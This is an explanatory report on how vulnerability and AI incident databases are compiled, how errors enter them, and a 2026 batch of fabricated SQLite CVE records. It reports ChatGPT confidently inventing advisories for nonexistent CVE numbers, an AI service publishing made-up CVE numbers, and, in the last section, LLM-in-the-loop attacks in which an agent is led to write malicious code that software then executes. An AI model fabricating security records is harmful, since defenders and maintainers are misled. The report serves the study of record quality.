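# Data Quality and Error Propagation in AI Vulnerability and Incident Databases

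## Who keeps the records and what is checked at each step

Research on AI security and safety draws on public records of software vulnerabilities and AI incidents. A software vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can exploit to read data, alter it or stop a system from working. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. No single organisation keeps all the records of either kind. An entry usually passes through several organisations, each of which adds information but checks less than a reader might expect.

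The main catalogue of vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which dates from 1999. According to the NVD, a government database that copies the list, the US non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it. Each entry is a CVE record with a unique number. For instance, CVE-2021-44228 is the flaw in the logging library Log4j known as Log4Shell. *All American CVE Rejects*, an undated post by the security company runZero, reports more than 300,000 published records.

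### From the finder to a CVE record

A researcher who finds a flaw in an open-source library can request a number for it from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program allows to assign numbers and publish records. Many CNAs are vendors that handle flaws in their own products. Others are open-source foundations, research companies, national response teams, or bug bounty platforms, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. *CVE Announce* (2026), the CVE Program's newsletter, reported in May that there were more than 500 CNAs. Before October 2016, MITRE wrote every description and published every record. The CVE Program has since handed both jobs to the CNAs, so two neighbouring records may now come from organisations with quite different habits.

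Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August, the CNA whose remit best fits the case has a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to assign a number. This CNA is often the vendor. If the flaw is already public and this CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the number. A record may therefore be created without any involvement from the vendor whose product it describes. The rules recommend that an outside CNA try to notify the vendor but do not require it, and a CNA of last resort such as MITRE may skip this step when the vendor is not itself a CNA.

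A CNA needs "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists before it assigns a CVE number. The CNA judges what counts as reasonable, and the rules do not require it to run the code or reproduce the attack. If it still cannot decide after an honest effort, the CVE Program advises it to assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the doubtful issue under one name. This helps defenders coordinate, but it means that a CVE number shows only that one organisation found a claim plausible or could not rule it out.

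The CNA then writes the record, which must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in English and link to at least one public document about it. (A CNA that cannot yet tell the type may say so for now.) Listing the version that fixes the flaw is only recommended, and the list of required content does not mention a severity score. The linked document must support the record, but it may be the CNA's own published notice of the vulnerability, called an advisory. In that case the CNA wrote both the record and the evidence for it, so the link does not provide independent confirmation.

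The CVE rules also do not provide for a second person to check a record before publication. A Root must review any CNA that breaks the rules seriously or repeatedly, and the CVE Board may expel that CNA.

### Published, disputed and rejected records

A CVE number starts out as reserved, meaning a CNA has set it aside without publishing any details. The record becomes published when the CNA fills it in and releases it, and rejected if the CNA withdraws it. A rejected record stays visible on the list to warn people to stop using the number. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* gives the usual grounds for rejection: the record duplicates another, the requester withdrew the request, or the CNA assigned the number wrongly. A CNA may also reject a published record if it concludes that no vulnerability exists, and it must explain its decision.

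A CVE record tagged "disputed" remains published. Anyone, including a vendor or maintainer, may dispute the record's contents or whether it describes a vulnerability. If the tag is added, it must include an explanation. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, as CVE Board members discuss in the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*, so a dispute can remain unresolved permanently.

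None of these labels shows whether the reported flaw is real. A rejected record may describe a real flaw that has another number, and a disputed record may be correct. Rejected records are hard to count because, as runZero points out, a CVE record has no easily accessible history of its changes. Even an accurate count would show only how often somebody noticed and pursued a problem, and would miss faulty records that nobody has contested.

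### Enrichment, package advisories and aggregators

The record reaches the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, within about an hour of publication. NVD takes no part in disclosure or in publishing CVE records, according to its *CVE FAQs*. It enriches records, which means adding data after publication. An analyst reads the linked documents, searches the web for more, and picks a code for the type of weakness from a standard list (a CWE label). If the record has no CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 based on a fixed set of judgments about the flaw, the analyst works one out. The analyst then adds a machine-readable statement of the affected products, which scanning tools can match against an inventory. A second experienced member of the team checks the result.

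That second check is the most formal one on the whole path, but the NVD uses only public material. The reviewer checks whether a score fits the documents, so a score can pass even if the attack they describe does not work. Many records also never reach this check, because since 15 April 2026 NIST has enriched only those that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). The status label "Enriched" means that the work is complete, "Not Scheduled" that none is planned for now, and "Modified After Enrichment" that the CVE record has changed since the analyst read it. In data downloaded through the programming interface, the first two appear as "Analyzed" and "Deferred".

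CISA has run a parallel programme, Vulnrichment, since 2024. It supplies missing scores and CWE labels, marks flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and rates how urgently defenders should act. It adds this information to a separate section of the CVE record. Siemens' *Missing Authentication Vulnerability in Node-RED on SIMATIC IoT2050 with Industrial OS* mentions another section, introduced in April 2026, where suppliers can comment on flaws their products inherit from other parties' components. Because a single record can now hold statements by the CNA, CISA and a supplier, a reference to "the severity score in the CVE record" is incomplete unless it identifies who assigned the score.

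Package advisories tell developers which releases of a library to avoid, and the GitHub Advisory Database is a large source of them. According to GitHub's *About global security advisories*, staff review some entries for validity and make sure that each has a full description and names the package. Other entries arrive automatically from the NVD feed. GitHub does not check these for validity or completeness, so its alerting tool, Dependabot, ignores them. Help Net Security's *In GitHub’s advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others* reports on a study of 288,604 advisories from 2019 to 2025, of which 23,563, about 8 per cent, had been reviewed. So when a vulnerability appears in the CVE list, the NVD and GitHub's database, all three entries may well come from one statement by a single CNA.

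Another source, OSV, uses a format built around packages, in which affected and fixed versions follow the numbering conventions of each package ecosystem. Converting a record to such a format takes judgment. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) describes the whole route from finder to scanner as a series of transformations between different ways of naming software. One release of Log4j appears as a file name in an installed program, a three-part coordinate in the Java package system Maven, and a long string of colons and asterisks in the NVD's product list. A scanner has to match all three to the same release. If it fails, it misses a real flaw or reports one that is not there, even when every record it used was correct. Such mismatches help explain why two scanners can return different lists for the same software.

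The last group is aggregators, sites and tools that republish other people's records, often with their own scores or summaries. The roles can easily overlap. VulDB is an aggregator, but it has also been a CNA since December 2021, and according to its *CVE Numbering Authority*, a submission to the site automatically starts the process of assigning a CVE number. VulDB leaves out rejected records whenever it can because, according to its *CVE Rejected*, they are not vulnerabilities. This policy is reasonable for a vulnerability database, but anyone who looks up a withdrawn number there finds no entry and has to check the CVE list to learn why.

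### From a news article to an incident record

AI incidents have no counterpart to the CNA, and most have no finder who files a report. Journalists usually report them instead. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives an example in which a local outlet reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and a regulator later opens an investigation.

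The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). The article enters the database as a report, which is a source document with its own title, date and text. Anyone may submit one. An editor then searches for an existing record of the same event and, if there is none, creates an incident record with a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, a date, and tags for who built the system, who operated it and who was harmed. The editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. To test causation, the editor also considers whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. When the regulator's notice appears, it is added to the same record as another report.

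The editor checks the record only against the article, which nobody checks against the event itself. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database records public allegations of harm or near harm and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". If later reporting undermines an account, editors should revise, reclassify or remove the record.

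To collect the AI Incident Database's early records, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, drew search terms from links that two researchers had assembled, then read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. No law required companies to report incidents to the project, so the database's *Initial Collection Methodology* calls the records "public incidents" and warns against treating them as all known incidents. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, about four reports per incident, according to figures from an MIT tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

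The robotaxi story could also go to the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, which likewise accepts submissions from the public. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm.

The third destination works without submissions. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, takes its material from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure in use since November 2024:

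1. A small language model discards news events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news.
2. The same models classify each article separately, and if the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label among them wins.
3. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in the type of harm, the severity and the country, using three articles from prominent outlets.
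4. The system finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The description mentions no human reader at any of these steps, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify the accuracy of the news it collects. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days. The OECD says anything later is likely to end up as a separate event, which would probably happen to the regulator's notice about the robotaxi. A human editor at AIID would attach the notice to the original record months later. The monitor also writes its summary only once, when it adds the event, so the summary may never reflect a correction published the following week.

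Automation lets AIM process about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Its methodology gives the resulting number of incidents and hazards as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another, and does not explain the difference. At 10 a day, AIM would take four and a half months to gather as many entries as AIID held in total in March 2026. At 30 a day, it would take under seven weeks. The two databases differ in volume partly because AIM also counts hazards and each database has its own rules for what makes one incident.

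The OECD's description of the current procedure contains no error rates, so it is hard to say how often the language models are wrong. Error rates are available for the older classifier, which Event Registry used until November 2024. In the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89 per cent of the items that this classifier marked as AI incidents were correct, and it found 90 per cent of the true ones. The test set contained 245 true incidents and only 94 near misses, and the two percentages together imply that the classifier wrongly marked about 27 of the 94 as incidents. In a stream of news where true incidents are rare, errors at that rate could produce a much larger share of false entries. The model that assigned the type of harm did worse, scoring 57 per cent. The OECD has been reprocessing the older entries with the newer method.

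Atherton and McGregor warn human editors against trusting automatically fetched text and against accepting weakly supported allegations about a company or politician they already distrust. AIID hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker addresses this gap by labeling AIID's records under two schemes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. One covers causes (whether a human or an AI acted, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment), and the other sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The labels make trends easier to chart, but the tracker adds no new evidence about the incidents, so finding the same pattern in AIID and in the tracker is not independent confirmation.

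The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) falls between the two families. Contributors submit its entries, which describe weaknesses in AI models and datasets, including bias. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities in it, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports.

### Six kinds of error

Errors in all these records fall into six kinds.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The vulnerability or event never existed | CVE records of invented flaws in the database engine SQLite |
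| Duplicate | Two or more records cover the same vulnerability or event | Two research firms find one flaw independently and each assigns it a number |
| Misattributed | The record names the wrong product, organisation, cause or discoverer | An editor assumes that an unnamed chatbot came from OpenAI because ChatGPT is so common |
| Wrong field | A score, label, version range or date is incorrect | The range of affected versions takes in a release that already contains the fix |
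| Missing | No record exists, or a field is empty | An AI system fails inside a company and no newspaper hears of it |
| Out of date | The entry was correct once, and the facts or the source have since changed | A summary from the first day of coverage still gives a casualty figure that the police later revised |

Outsiders can find it hard to tell these kinds of error apart. If a misattributed record names the wrong product, someone who tests that product for the flaw will find nothing and may conclude that the record was fabricated.

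The two families are prone to different errors because they record different things. A vulnerability lasts as long as copies of the affected version do. Years later, a sceptic can install that version, follow the description, see whether the attack works and compare the code before and after the fix. One competent person can expose a fabricated record this way, although no step between the finder's report and the scanner requires anyone to try. If the software runs only on its provider's servers, as many AI services do, outsiders have no old version to test once the provider has changed the service. The CVE Program requires a special tag for records that concern only such products.

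An AI incident is usually over before anyone records it, so the record has to rely on articles and sometimes a court filing or a regulator's report. Rerunning the system may not help, because products change while keeping the same name. Atherton and McGregor caution against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. An incident record can therefore accurately reflect its sources and still be false, and additional reports do little to prevent this if they all rewrite one original story. A vulnerability goes unrecorded when nobody finds it or no CNA accepts it, whereas an incident goes unrecorded when the press does not cover it. As a result, according to the guide, wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are likely to be overrepresented among recorded incidents.

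A single flaw in an AI product can fall under both vulnerability and incident databases. While the flaw has only been demonstrated, it may have a CVE record, and AIID will normally classify it as an "issue" rather than an incident. If attackers then use it against someone, the flaw can still be tested, but whether the attack enters the incident databases depends largely on whether anyone writes about it.

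## Checking that a recorded vulnerability exists

Nobody between the finder and the scanner has to run the code, so a reader who needs to know whether a recorded flaw is real must check it or find somebody who has. The check has four steps, of which the first two take minutes and often settle the matter:

1. Read the record's state in the CVE list itself, because copies on other sites can be out of date. Note which CNA assigned the number and who wrote the documents that the record links to.
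2. Look for the maintainer's confirmation on the project's security page or in its release notes, and for the commit (a logged change to the source code) that fixed the flaw.
3. Download the source code of the version named in the record and find the functions and lines that the record or its advisory cites.
4. Build that version in an isolated environment and run the demonstration, or proof of concept, that came with the report.

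A fixing commit or a working demonstration is strong evidence that a flaw exists. The lack of one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since many maintainers never answer reports and a demonstration can fail because of a typo. The best way to catch a fabricated record is to compare it with the source code, but this only works when the code is public.

### Six records for SQLite

In the last week of July 2026, MITRE published a batch of CVE records for SQLite, a small database engine built into many phones and web browsers. The supporting advisories were all in one new GitHub repository with no visible connection to the SQLite project. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, tested six of the records for the security company JFrog. Each described a use-after-free, in which a program releases a block of memory and then keeps using it. This can crash the program or let an attacker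 run code.

Berger compared each advisory with the official source code, compiled the releases in isolated containers and ran the supplied database commands unchanged under AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors.

| Record | Score | What the advisory cites | What the source code contains | Result of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | The function `exprComputeOperands()` in version 3.41 | SQLite gained this function only in mid-2025 | Ran without a crash |
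| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | A fix in version 3.51.3 | The file `expr.c` did not change between 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 | Invalid SQL, which the parser refused |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | Lines 1012 and 1026 of `expr.c` | A comment and a request for memory | Ran and returned the expected output |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | The function `jsonBlobEdit()` in version 3.41 | SQLite gained this function in a later version | Stopped at a "malformed JSON" error |
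| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c` | The file has 2,706 lines | Stopped while parsing the JSON |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | A deletion function that takes one argument | The function takes two, and SQLite clears the pointer straight afterwards | Returned sorted results as normal |

Three of the six demonstrations stopped before they reached the code in question. Their failure to cause a crash is not evidence either way, since a careless report of a real bug could fail in the same way. Those three cases have to be judged by comparing the reports with the source code, which also gives the best reason to dismiss CVE-2026-51302. According to the advisory, SQLite releases some memory in `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg()`. That function only puts a register number back on a list for reuse, so it leaves no released memory that could be misused afterwards.

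Although the function is missing from version 3.41, the finder could still have had a real flaw and given the wrong version number. Petr Khartskhaev, who maintains the SQLite package for the Linux distribution Fedora, looked into this after Nair passed on the claim in *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (2026). Khartskhaev found that the cited line numbers match only the newest branch, 3.53.4, and that the code there had barely changed since version 3.45.0. In that code, the function exits each time after releasing the memory, and the demonstration did not work. The labels in the code suggest that it inserts values into JSON data, although the record blamed the function that removes them. Berger separately examined the removal function in version 3.41.0, the version named in the record, and found no fault. Khartskhaev gave the same answer to a second ticket, Nair's *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* (2026), because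 its record described the same piece of code as a separate flaw.

Berger also audited all 55 advisories from the GitHub account and judged that 54 were fabricated and the other contained a real bug with unverified details. The evidence for this wider verdict is weaker, since Berger shows the working for only six advisories and does not identify the real bug.

### From publication to rejection

The surviving records and posts allow a fairly exact timeline. Times are in UTC.

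- **7 June.** MITRE reserved the number CVE-2026-51297, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026), a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre.
- **27 July.** MITRE published the first records. At 15:41 the Dutch cyber security centre issued an automatically generated notice, NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). At 16:01 an import script created Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), an entry in the Linux company's bug tracker.
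- **28 July.** Nair opened the two Fedora tickets at 08:27 and 08:37. Khartskhaev closed both shortly after 13:00, calling them "completely bogus reports".
- **29 July.** SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, warned users about "many dozen" such records. By the end of that day, NVD's *CVE-2026-51304 Detail* (2026) had a list of affected products.
- **30 July.** This is the date on JFrog's post. Berger had seen a Red Hat score of 10.0 for CVE-2026-51302 the day before and now saw 7.6. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294*, MITRE published another false SQLite record on the same day.
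- **31 July.** MITRE rejected CVE-2026-51297 and CVE-2026-51302 at 14:34. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, told the oss-security mailing list that MITRE seemed to have rejected "the whole lot".
- **4 August.** Hipp confirmed that the records were gone and wrote that MITRE had never contacted SQLite's developers.

Khartskhaev refuted two of the records within a day of publication, but MITRE took three more days to withdraw the batch. In the meantime, other organisations rated the severity of flaws that did not exist. Berger writes that NVD flagged the records as critical and that CISA agreed. However, on 28 July NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) had no NVD assessment and listed CISA as the source of the weakness label. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the 9.8 severity score was added together with an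 urgency rating in CISA's format, so the score probably came from CISA.

The 10.0 score differs from the 9.8 only by including the judgment that the damage could spread beyond SQLite to other components. Red Hat later cut the score to 7.6, still assuming that a flaw existed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* gives the company's final position, which is that it analysed SQLite itself and found its products unaffected. The sentence "A flaw was found in SQLite" still appears above that statement. The check begins with the CVE list because OpenCVE's copy showed "10.0 Critical" beside "Rejected" even after the rejection.

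### Why no step stopped them

SQLite is not a CNA, so the request went to MITRE, the CNA of last resort for products that no other CNA covers. In this role, MITRE promises to assess "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence of a vulnerability. The requester must name the affected product, categorise the flaw and declare a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, calls this an "honor system". CNAs that cover other people's code often lack the money to test each claim, or the software and equipment to reproduce it.

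Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) preserves the record for CVE-2026-51302 as MITRE first published it, with "n/a" entered for the vendor, product, version and type of problem. The record could still meet the CVE Program's rules on required content, because the program lets the written description supply whatever the separate fields leave out, and this description mentioned SQLite 3.41 and a use-after-free. The program also requires a public supporting document, but a page in the claimant's own repository could satisfy that requirement.

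One participant in the SQLite forum assumed that the rules required MITRE to contact the developers. As a CNA of last resort, MITRE could skip this step, so it may have followed the rules throughout. But an email to Hipp would probably have exposed the whole batch. MITRE also assumes in its policy that flaws in products without their own CNA tend to carry less risk and affect software with limited distribution, but SQLite is a clear exception.

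Berger puts much of the blame on NVD's backlog, arguing that its analysts validated incoming records until the system broke down in February 2024. This probably overstates NVD's role, since its analysts work only from public documents. NVD processed CVE-2026-51304 while it was still published and labelled one of the record's two links "Third Party Advisory". More analysts doing the same job might have improved the fabricated records' product lists without detecting the fabrication.

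Hipp complains that MITRE accepts a record from anybody without validation, "But boy do they require validation to get one taken down!" The written procedures support his complaint. A requester needs a good-faith belief, whereas an earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* called for anyone disputing a record to document their reasons and provide evidence, such as engineering findings. The stricter standard for disputes has a purpose, since a vendor embarrassed by a real flaw would also want its record removed. But it leaves maintainers to disprove claims that take almost no effort to make.

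False records were a known problem before this case. *Got a bogus CVE?*, a public list on GitHub, was already collecting them in 2024. For the second half of 2026, MITRE planned to verify vendors' requests by their internet domains, ask for better data on its form and add technology to help sort claims. Some projects have become CNAs to control records about their own code, but Hipp does not want to do the paperwork.

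### Text detectors as evidence

One of Berger's four grounds for suspicion is a result from GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. GPTZero flagged all 55 advisories as AI-generated, and it may have been right. But by Berger's count, 54 of them were false and one described a real bug, so the result did not help separate the false reports from the true one.

AI tools were also finding genuine flaws in SQLite that year. Voss writes on a personal blog that the release of version 3.53.0 in April 2026 set off a rush of AI-aided bug reports. Three patch releases followed, and the last, 3.53.4, consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI had found. A maintainer who rejected every machine-written report that spring would probably have discarded reports of some of these bugs.

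The same objection applies to judging reports by their origin. Hipp told readers they could "probably assume" any new CVE record against SQLite was fake. That was sensible advice for that week but would be a poor permanent rule. If the one real bug in JFrog's audit had a CVE record, and MITRE did reject the whole batch, the clean-up removed a true record along with the false ones. An unknown account and machine-like prose are good reasons to check a report early. A citation of line 3555 in a file with 2,706 lines is much better evidence that a report is false, because it concerns the claim itself.

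The Linux company SUSE used AI in a more promising way, to check whether the claims were true rather than who wrote them. According to Hipp, it ran many of the records through Anthropic's model Claude, which labelled them as fabricated. Hipp does not report what material SUSE gave Claude or how often Claude would mislabel a genuine record as fabricated, so these labels are supporting evidence at most.

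### Disputes about code that exists

The parties to a dispute often agree on what the code does but disagree about whether an attacker gains anything from it. One example is CVE-2026-35021, which concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. VulnCheck, a security company and CNA, published the record on 6 April 2026 and scored it 8.4.

VulnCheck's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection via promptEditor.ts* (2026) presents the finder's case. When Claude Code opens a prompt in a text editor, it inserts a double-quoted file path into a command for the system's shell, the program that executes typed commands. Under standard shell rules, double quotes do not stop the shell from executing text inside `$()` or backticks, so an attacker who controlled the file path could run commands with the user's privileges.

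The case against the record became public only when VulnCheck withdrew it. The change history in *CVE-2026-35021* (2026), a page on cvefeed.io, shows that VulnCheck added the "disputed" tag on 13 April and rejected the record on 29 May, stating that the code "cannot be triggered through normal usage of Claude Code". This means that an attacker has no ordinary way to get a malicious path into the command, although "normal usage" does not rule out an unusual set-up that would provide one. The stated reason is consistent with the finder's account of double quotes. For more than six weeks, the record carried the tag without the explanation that the CVE Program requires. Meanwhile, NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* showed "Disputed" alongside an unchanged score of 8.4.

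Both this record and the fabricated SQLite records are marked as rejected, and the stated reasons may not distinguish them. MITRE's notice on the SQLite records reads "Further investigation showed that it was not a security issue", which could equally describe a harmless bug. To count fabricated records, a researcher has to check the evidence for each one.

A related record, CVE-2026-35022, concerns Claude Code's authentication helper, whose command comes from a configuration setting. OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) marked the record as disputed in July, but its status may have changed since. OSV's copies can be out of date: *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) still listed the other Claude Code record with a severity score of 8.4 almost six weeks after its rejection.

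In late 2025, subscribers to the oss-security list also argued at length about whether a program must defend itself against its own configuration. VulDB, acting as a CNA, had published three records about dnsmasq, a small network server, and four about Kamailio, which handles internet phone calls. To exploit the reported bugs, an attacker would need to supply a malicious configuration file. Solar Designer (2025), in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, objected that most programs treat such files as trusted input. An administrator can destroy a system by typing `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files, but nobody would assign a CVE number to that command. If someone who can edit the configuration file already has equivalent power, the bug doesn't let them do anything more.

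VulDB argued in its reply, which Solar Designer posted in full, that configuration files do not always come from an administrator. People download them from websites, copy them from malicious repositories or get them from language models that hallucinate. A web control panel might also let a user with limited rights change the settings of a dnsmasq process that started with full system privileges. The user could then corrupt the process's memory and gain privileges that the panel was supposed to withhold. Even a crash could matter if another program used dnsmasq's exit code to make a security decision.

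Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who can write the file and what else that person can already do. The CVE Program's rules at the time advised CNAs against treating well-documented changes to non-default settings by an authorised user as vulnerabilities. VulDB pointed out that the rules did not prohibit it. The August 2026 rules keep the advice and add guidance on insecure default settings, but they do not resolve the case of the limited user with a control panel. Solar Designer partly changed position, acknowledging that a CNA would find such cases hard to judge without the maintainers and that the first criticism may have been too harsh.

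Johansson (2025), in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, explained that Kamailio's developers took VulDB's email for spam because it was vague, did not name Kamailio and came from an unfamiliar server. VulDB complained that more than 99 per cent of its notices over several years had gone unanswered, and that lawyers often pressed it to revoke records. It rejected the three dnsmasq records in early November, after Art Manion, a CVE Board member, asked it to mark them as disputed. Johansson concluded that VulDB had not looked into the matter fully. VulDB says its policy is to flag an entry when a dispute is reasonable and to reject the CVE record only when the entry is "entirely wrong".

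A few days earlier, VulDB had defended its reviewers by reporting that it had published 5,099 CVE records so far in 2025 and had to reject only nine, about 0.2 per cent, for technical reasons. Rejecting the three dnsmasq records would raise that count to 12. The count also leaves out faulty records that nobody contested, which matters when so few vendors reply. VulDB compared its rate with a 14 per cent rejection rate across all CNAs, but that rate probably includes many CVE numbers that never described a flaw, because CNAs must also reject numbers they never use.

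Two other VulDB records in the same discussion were already tagged "disputed" over whether the flaw existed at all. They concerned GNU Bison, a tool for building parsers, and according to their descriptions, the problem did not appear in a test of version 3.8.2. Solar Designer wondered whether an AI had invented the code or the finder had reported another project's flaw against Bison. The Claude Code record later received the same tag, so readers have to open the explanation, if there is one, to learn whether the parties disagree about the flaw's existence or its importance.

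### Invented CVE numbers

A language model can also produce a CVE number that has no record. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) tested how ChatGPT handled such numbers. They took 100 real CVE numbers from GitHub's advisory database and generated 100 more at random, keeping only those absent from NVD. For each number, they asked ChatGPT for a title, affected product, severity, weakness type, date and description.

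ChatGPT produced a plausible advisory for 96 of the 100 real vulnerability numbers and 97 of the invented ones. One person judged plausibility, which meant only that the text was consistent and looked credible. For the real numbers, 95 of the descriptions were totally different from the true ones, and the other five were not close either. The model was therefore making up nearly all of its advisories, even when a real record existed.

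In a second test, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of the 100 invented numbers was real or fake, and it identified none as fake. It did much better when given the text of a real advisory, returning the correct number in 94 of 100 cases. The prompt in the first test may have made invented answers more likely because it restricted the output to the requested fields, leaving little room to indicate that the information was unknown. The results date from June 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, especially those that can look up a number before answering.

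Invented CVE numbers have also turned up in commercial products. *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine* (Jericho, 2025) accused Fletch AI, a threat intelligence service that the security company F5 had acquired, of publishing CVE numbers that its software had made up. Jericho had seen many such cases, which hardly anyone else seemed to notice.

Searching the CVE list exposes most invented numbers in seconds. NVD is less suitable because it lacks numbers that a CNA has reserved but not yet published, so a few of the 100 "invented" numbers in the 2025 test may have belonged to a CNA.

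## Deciding which records describe the same AI vulnerability and whose it is

A researcher can still miscount real flaws. The CVE Program's numbers should prevent this, but GitHub also gives each advisory its own ID, which begins with GHSA, and OSV republishes GitHub's advisories along with those from other sources. A researcher who adds up the rows from several databases will therefore count some flaws two or three times. Using only CVE records will miss the flaws that never got a CVE number.

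### Joining records of the same flaw

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, had to solve this problem to study flaws in software that uses large language models (LLMs). They began with the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and searched for those names in the product and package fields of three databases. The search returned 1,489 records from GitHub, 550 from NVD and 1,751 from OSV. Merging reduced these 3,790 records to 2,888 vulnerabilities, so nearly a quarter of the rows were repeats. The merge had three steps:

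1. Join records through their alias fields, where a database lists the other numbers for the same flaw.
2. Join records that link to the same pull request, issue or commit.
3. Compare the records that lack such cross-references by hand.

Aliases are usually reliable enough for a script to use, but the record an alias points to may not be published yet. OSV's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* (2026) concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, and lists CVE-2026-41397 as an alias. The advisory came out on 3 April 2026, and NVD published the matching record on 28 April. A researcher who downloaded both databases between those dates could have concluded that the flaw had no CVE record.

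Matching records by shared links carries the opposite risk, because one commit can fix several flaws and a script that merges every record citing it will count them as one. If Ma and colleagues merged any records only because they shared a link, their total of 2,888 may be slightly too low.

Matching titles are even weaker evidence that two records describe the same flaw. cnb.cool's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), a copy of a tracker built by the security engineer Jerry Gamblin, lists CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485 under the same title, which describes script injection through the assistant's name or picture. The first record's weakness code, for cross-site scripting, fits that title, but the second record has CWE-61, the code for unsafe handling of symbolic links (shortcuts in a file system). Somebody has to read both fixes to find out whether the second record is a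 duplicate with the wrong code or a separate flaw with the wrong title.

Product names also change. OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and the tracker recommends six search terms to find all its CVE records. CVE-2026-24763 still has "clawdbot" as both vendor and product, so a search of those fields for "openclaw" misses it.

Duplicates can arise within one database. On 20 March 2026 at 15:16 UTC, NVD published CVE-2026-22172, a flaw that let some OpenClaw users give themselves administrator rights. Fifteen minutes later, a second GitHub advisory for the flaw appeared, probably through the automatic import from NVD. OSV's *GHSA-x49q-fhhm-r9jf* (2026) shows that GitHub withdrew it at 17:24, and GitLab's *GHSA-x49q-fhhm-r9jf* (2026) identifies the OpenClaw project's advisory it duplicated. The withdrawn entry is still rated critical and marked "reviewed" by GitHub, so a researcher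 who keeps only reviewed advisories will count the flaw twice. The security company Corgea lists 100 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, including entries titled "Duplicate Advisory". Removing every entry with a withdrawal date avoids this double counting.

### Deciding whether AI is involved

Five security researchers judged 2,772 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities to be unrelated to language models, even though all of them came from components on an AI bounty platform. The researchers labelled the vulnerabilities independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. For each one, they traced where an attacker's input enters the program and how it moves through the code and any model, and checked whether the attack needs the model. Of the remaining 116, 41 met the narrower definition of an "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerability, meaning that an action of the model triggers it.

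CVE-2025-46725, in the agent framework Langroid, meets this definition. An attacker gets the agent to write a malicious expression into a query plan, and the program then evaluates the expression as code. CVE-2024-11394, in the Hugging Face library Transformers, does not meet it, because a malicious model file runs the attacker's code while the program is loading the file, before the model has produced any output. In 20 of the 41 cases the software runs code or expressions that the model wrote, and in seven it runs database queries from the model. Another seven depend on the model choosing a tool or its inputs, and in the last seven the software displays or parses the model's output unsafely.

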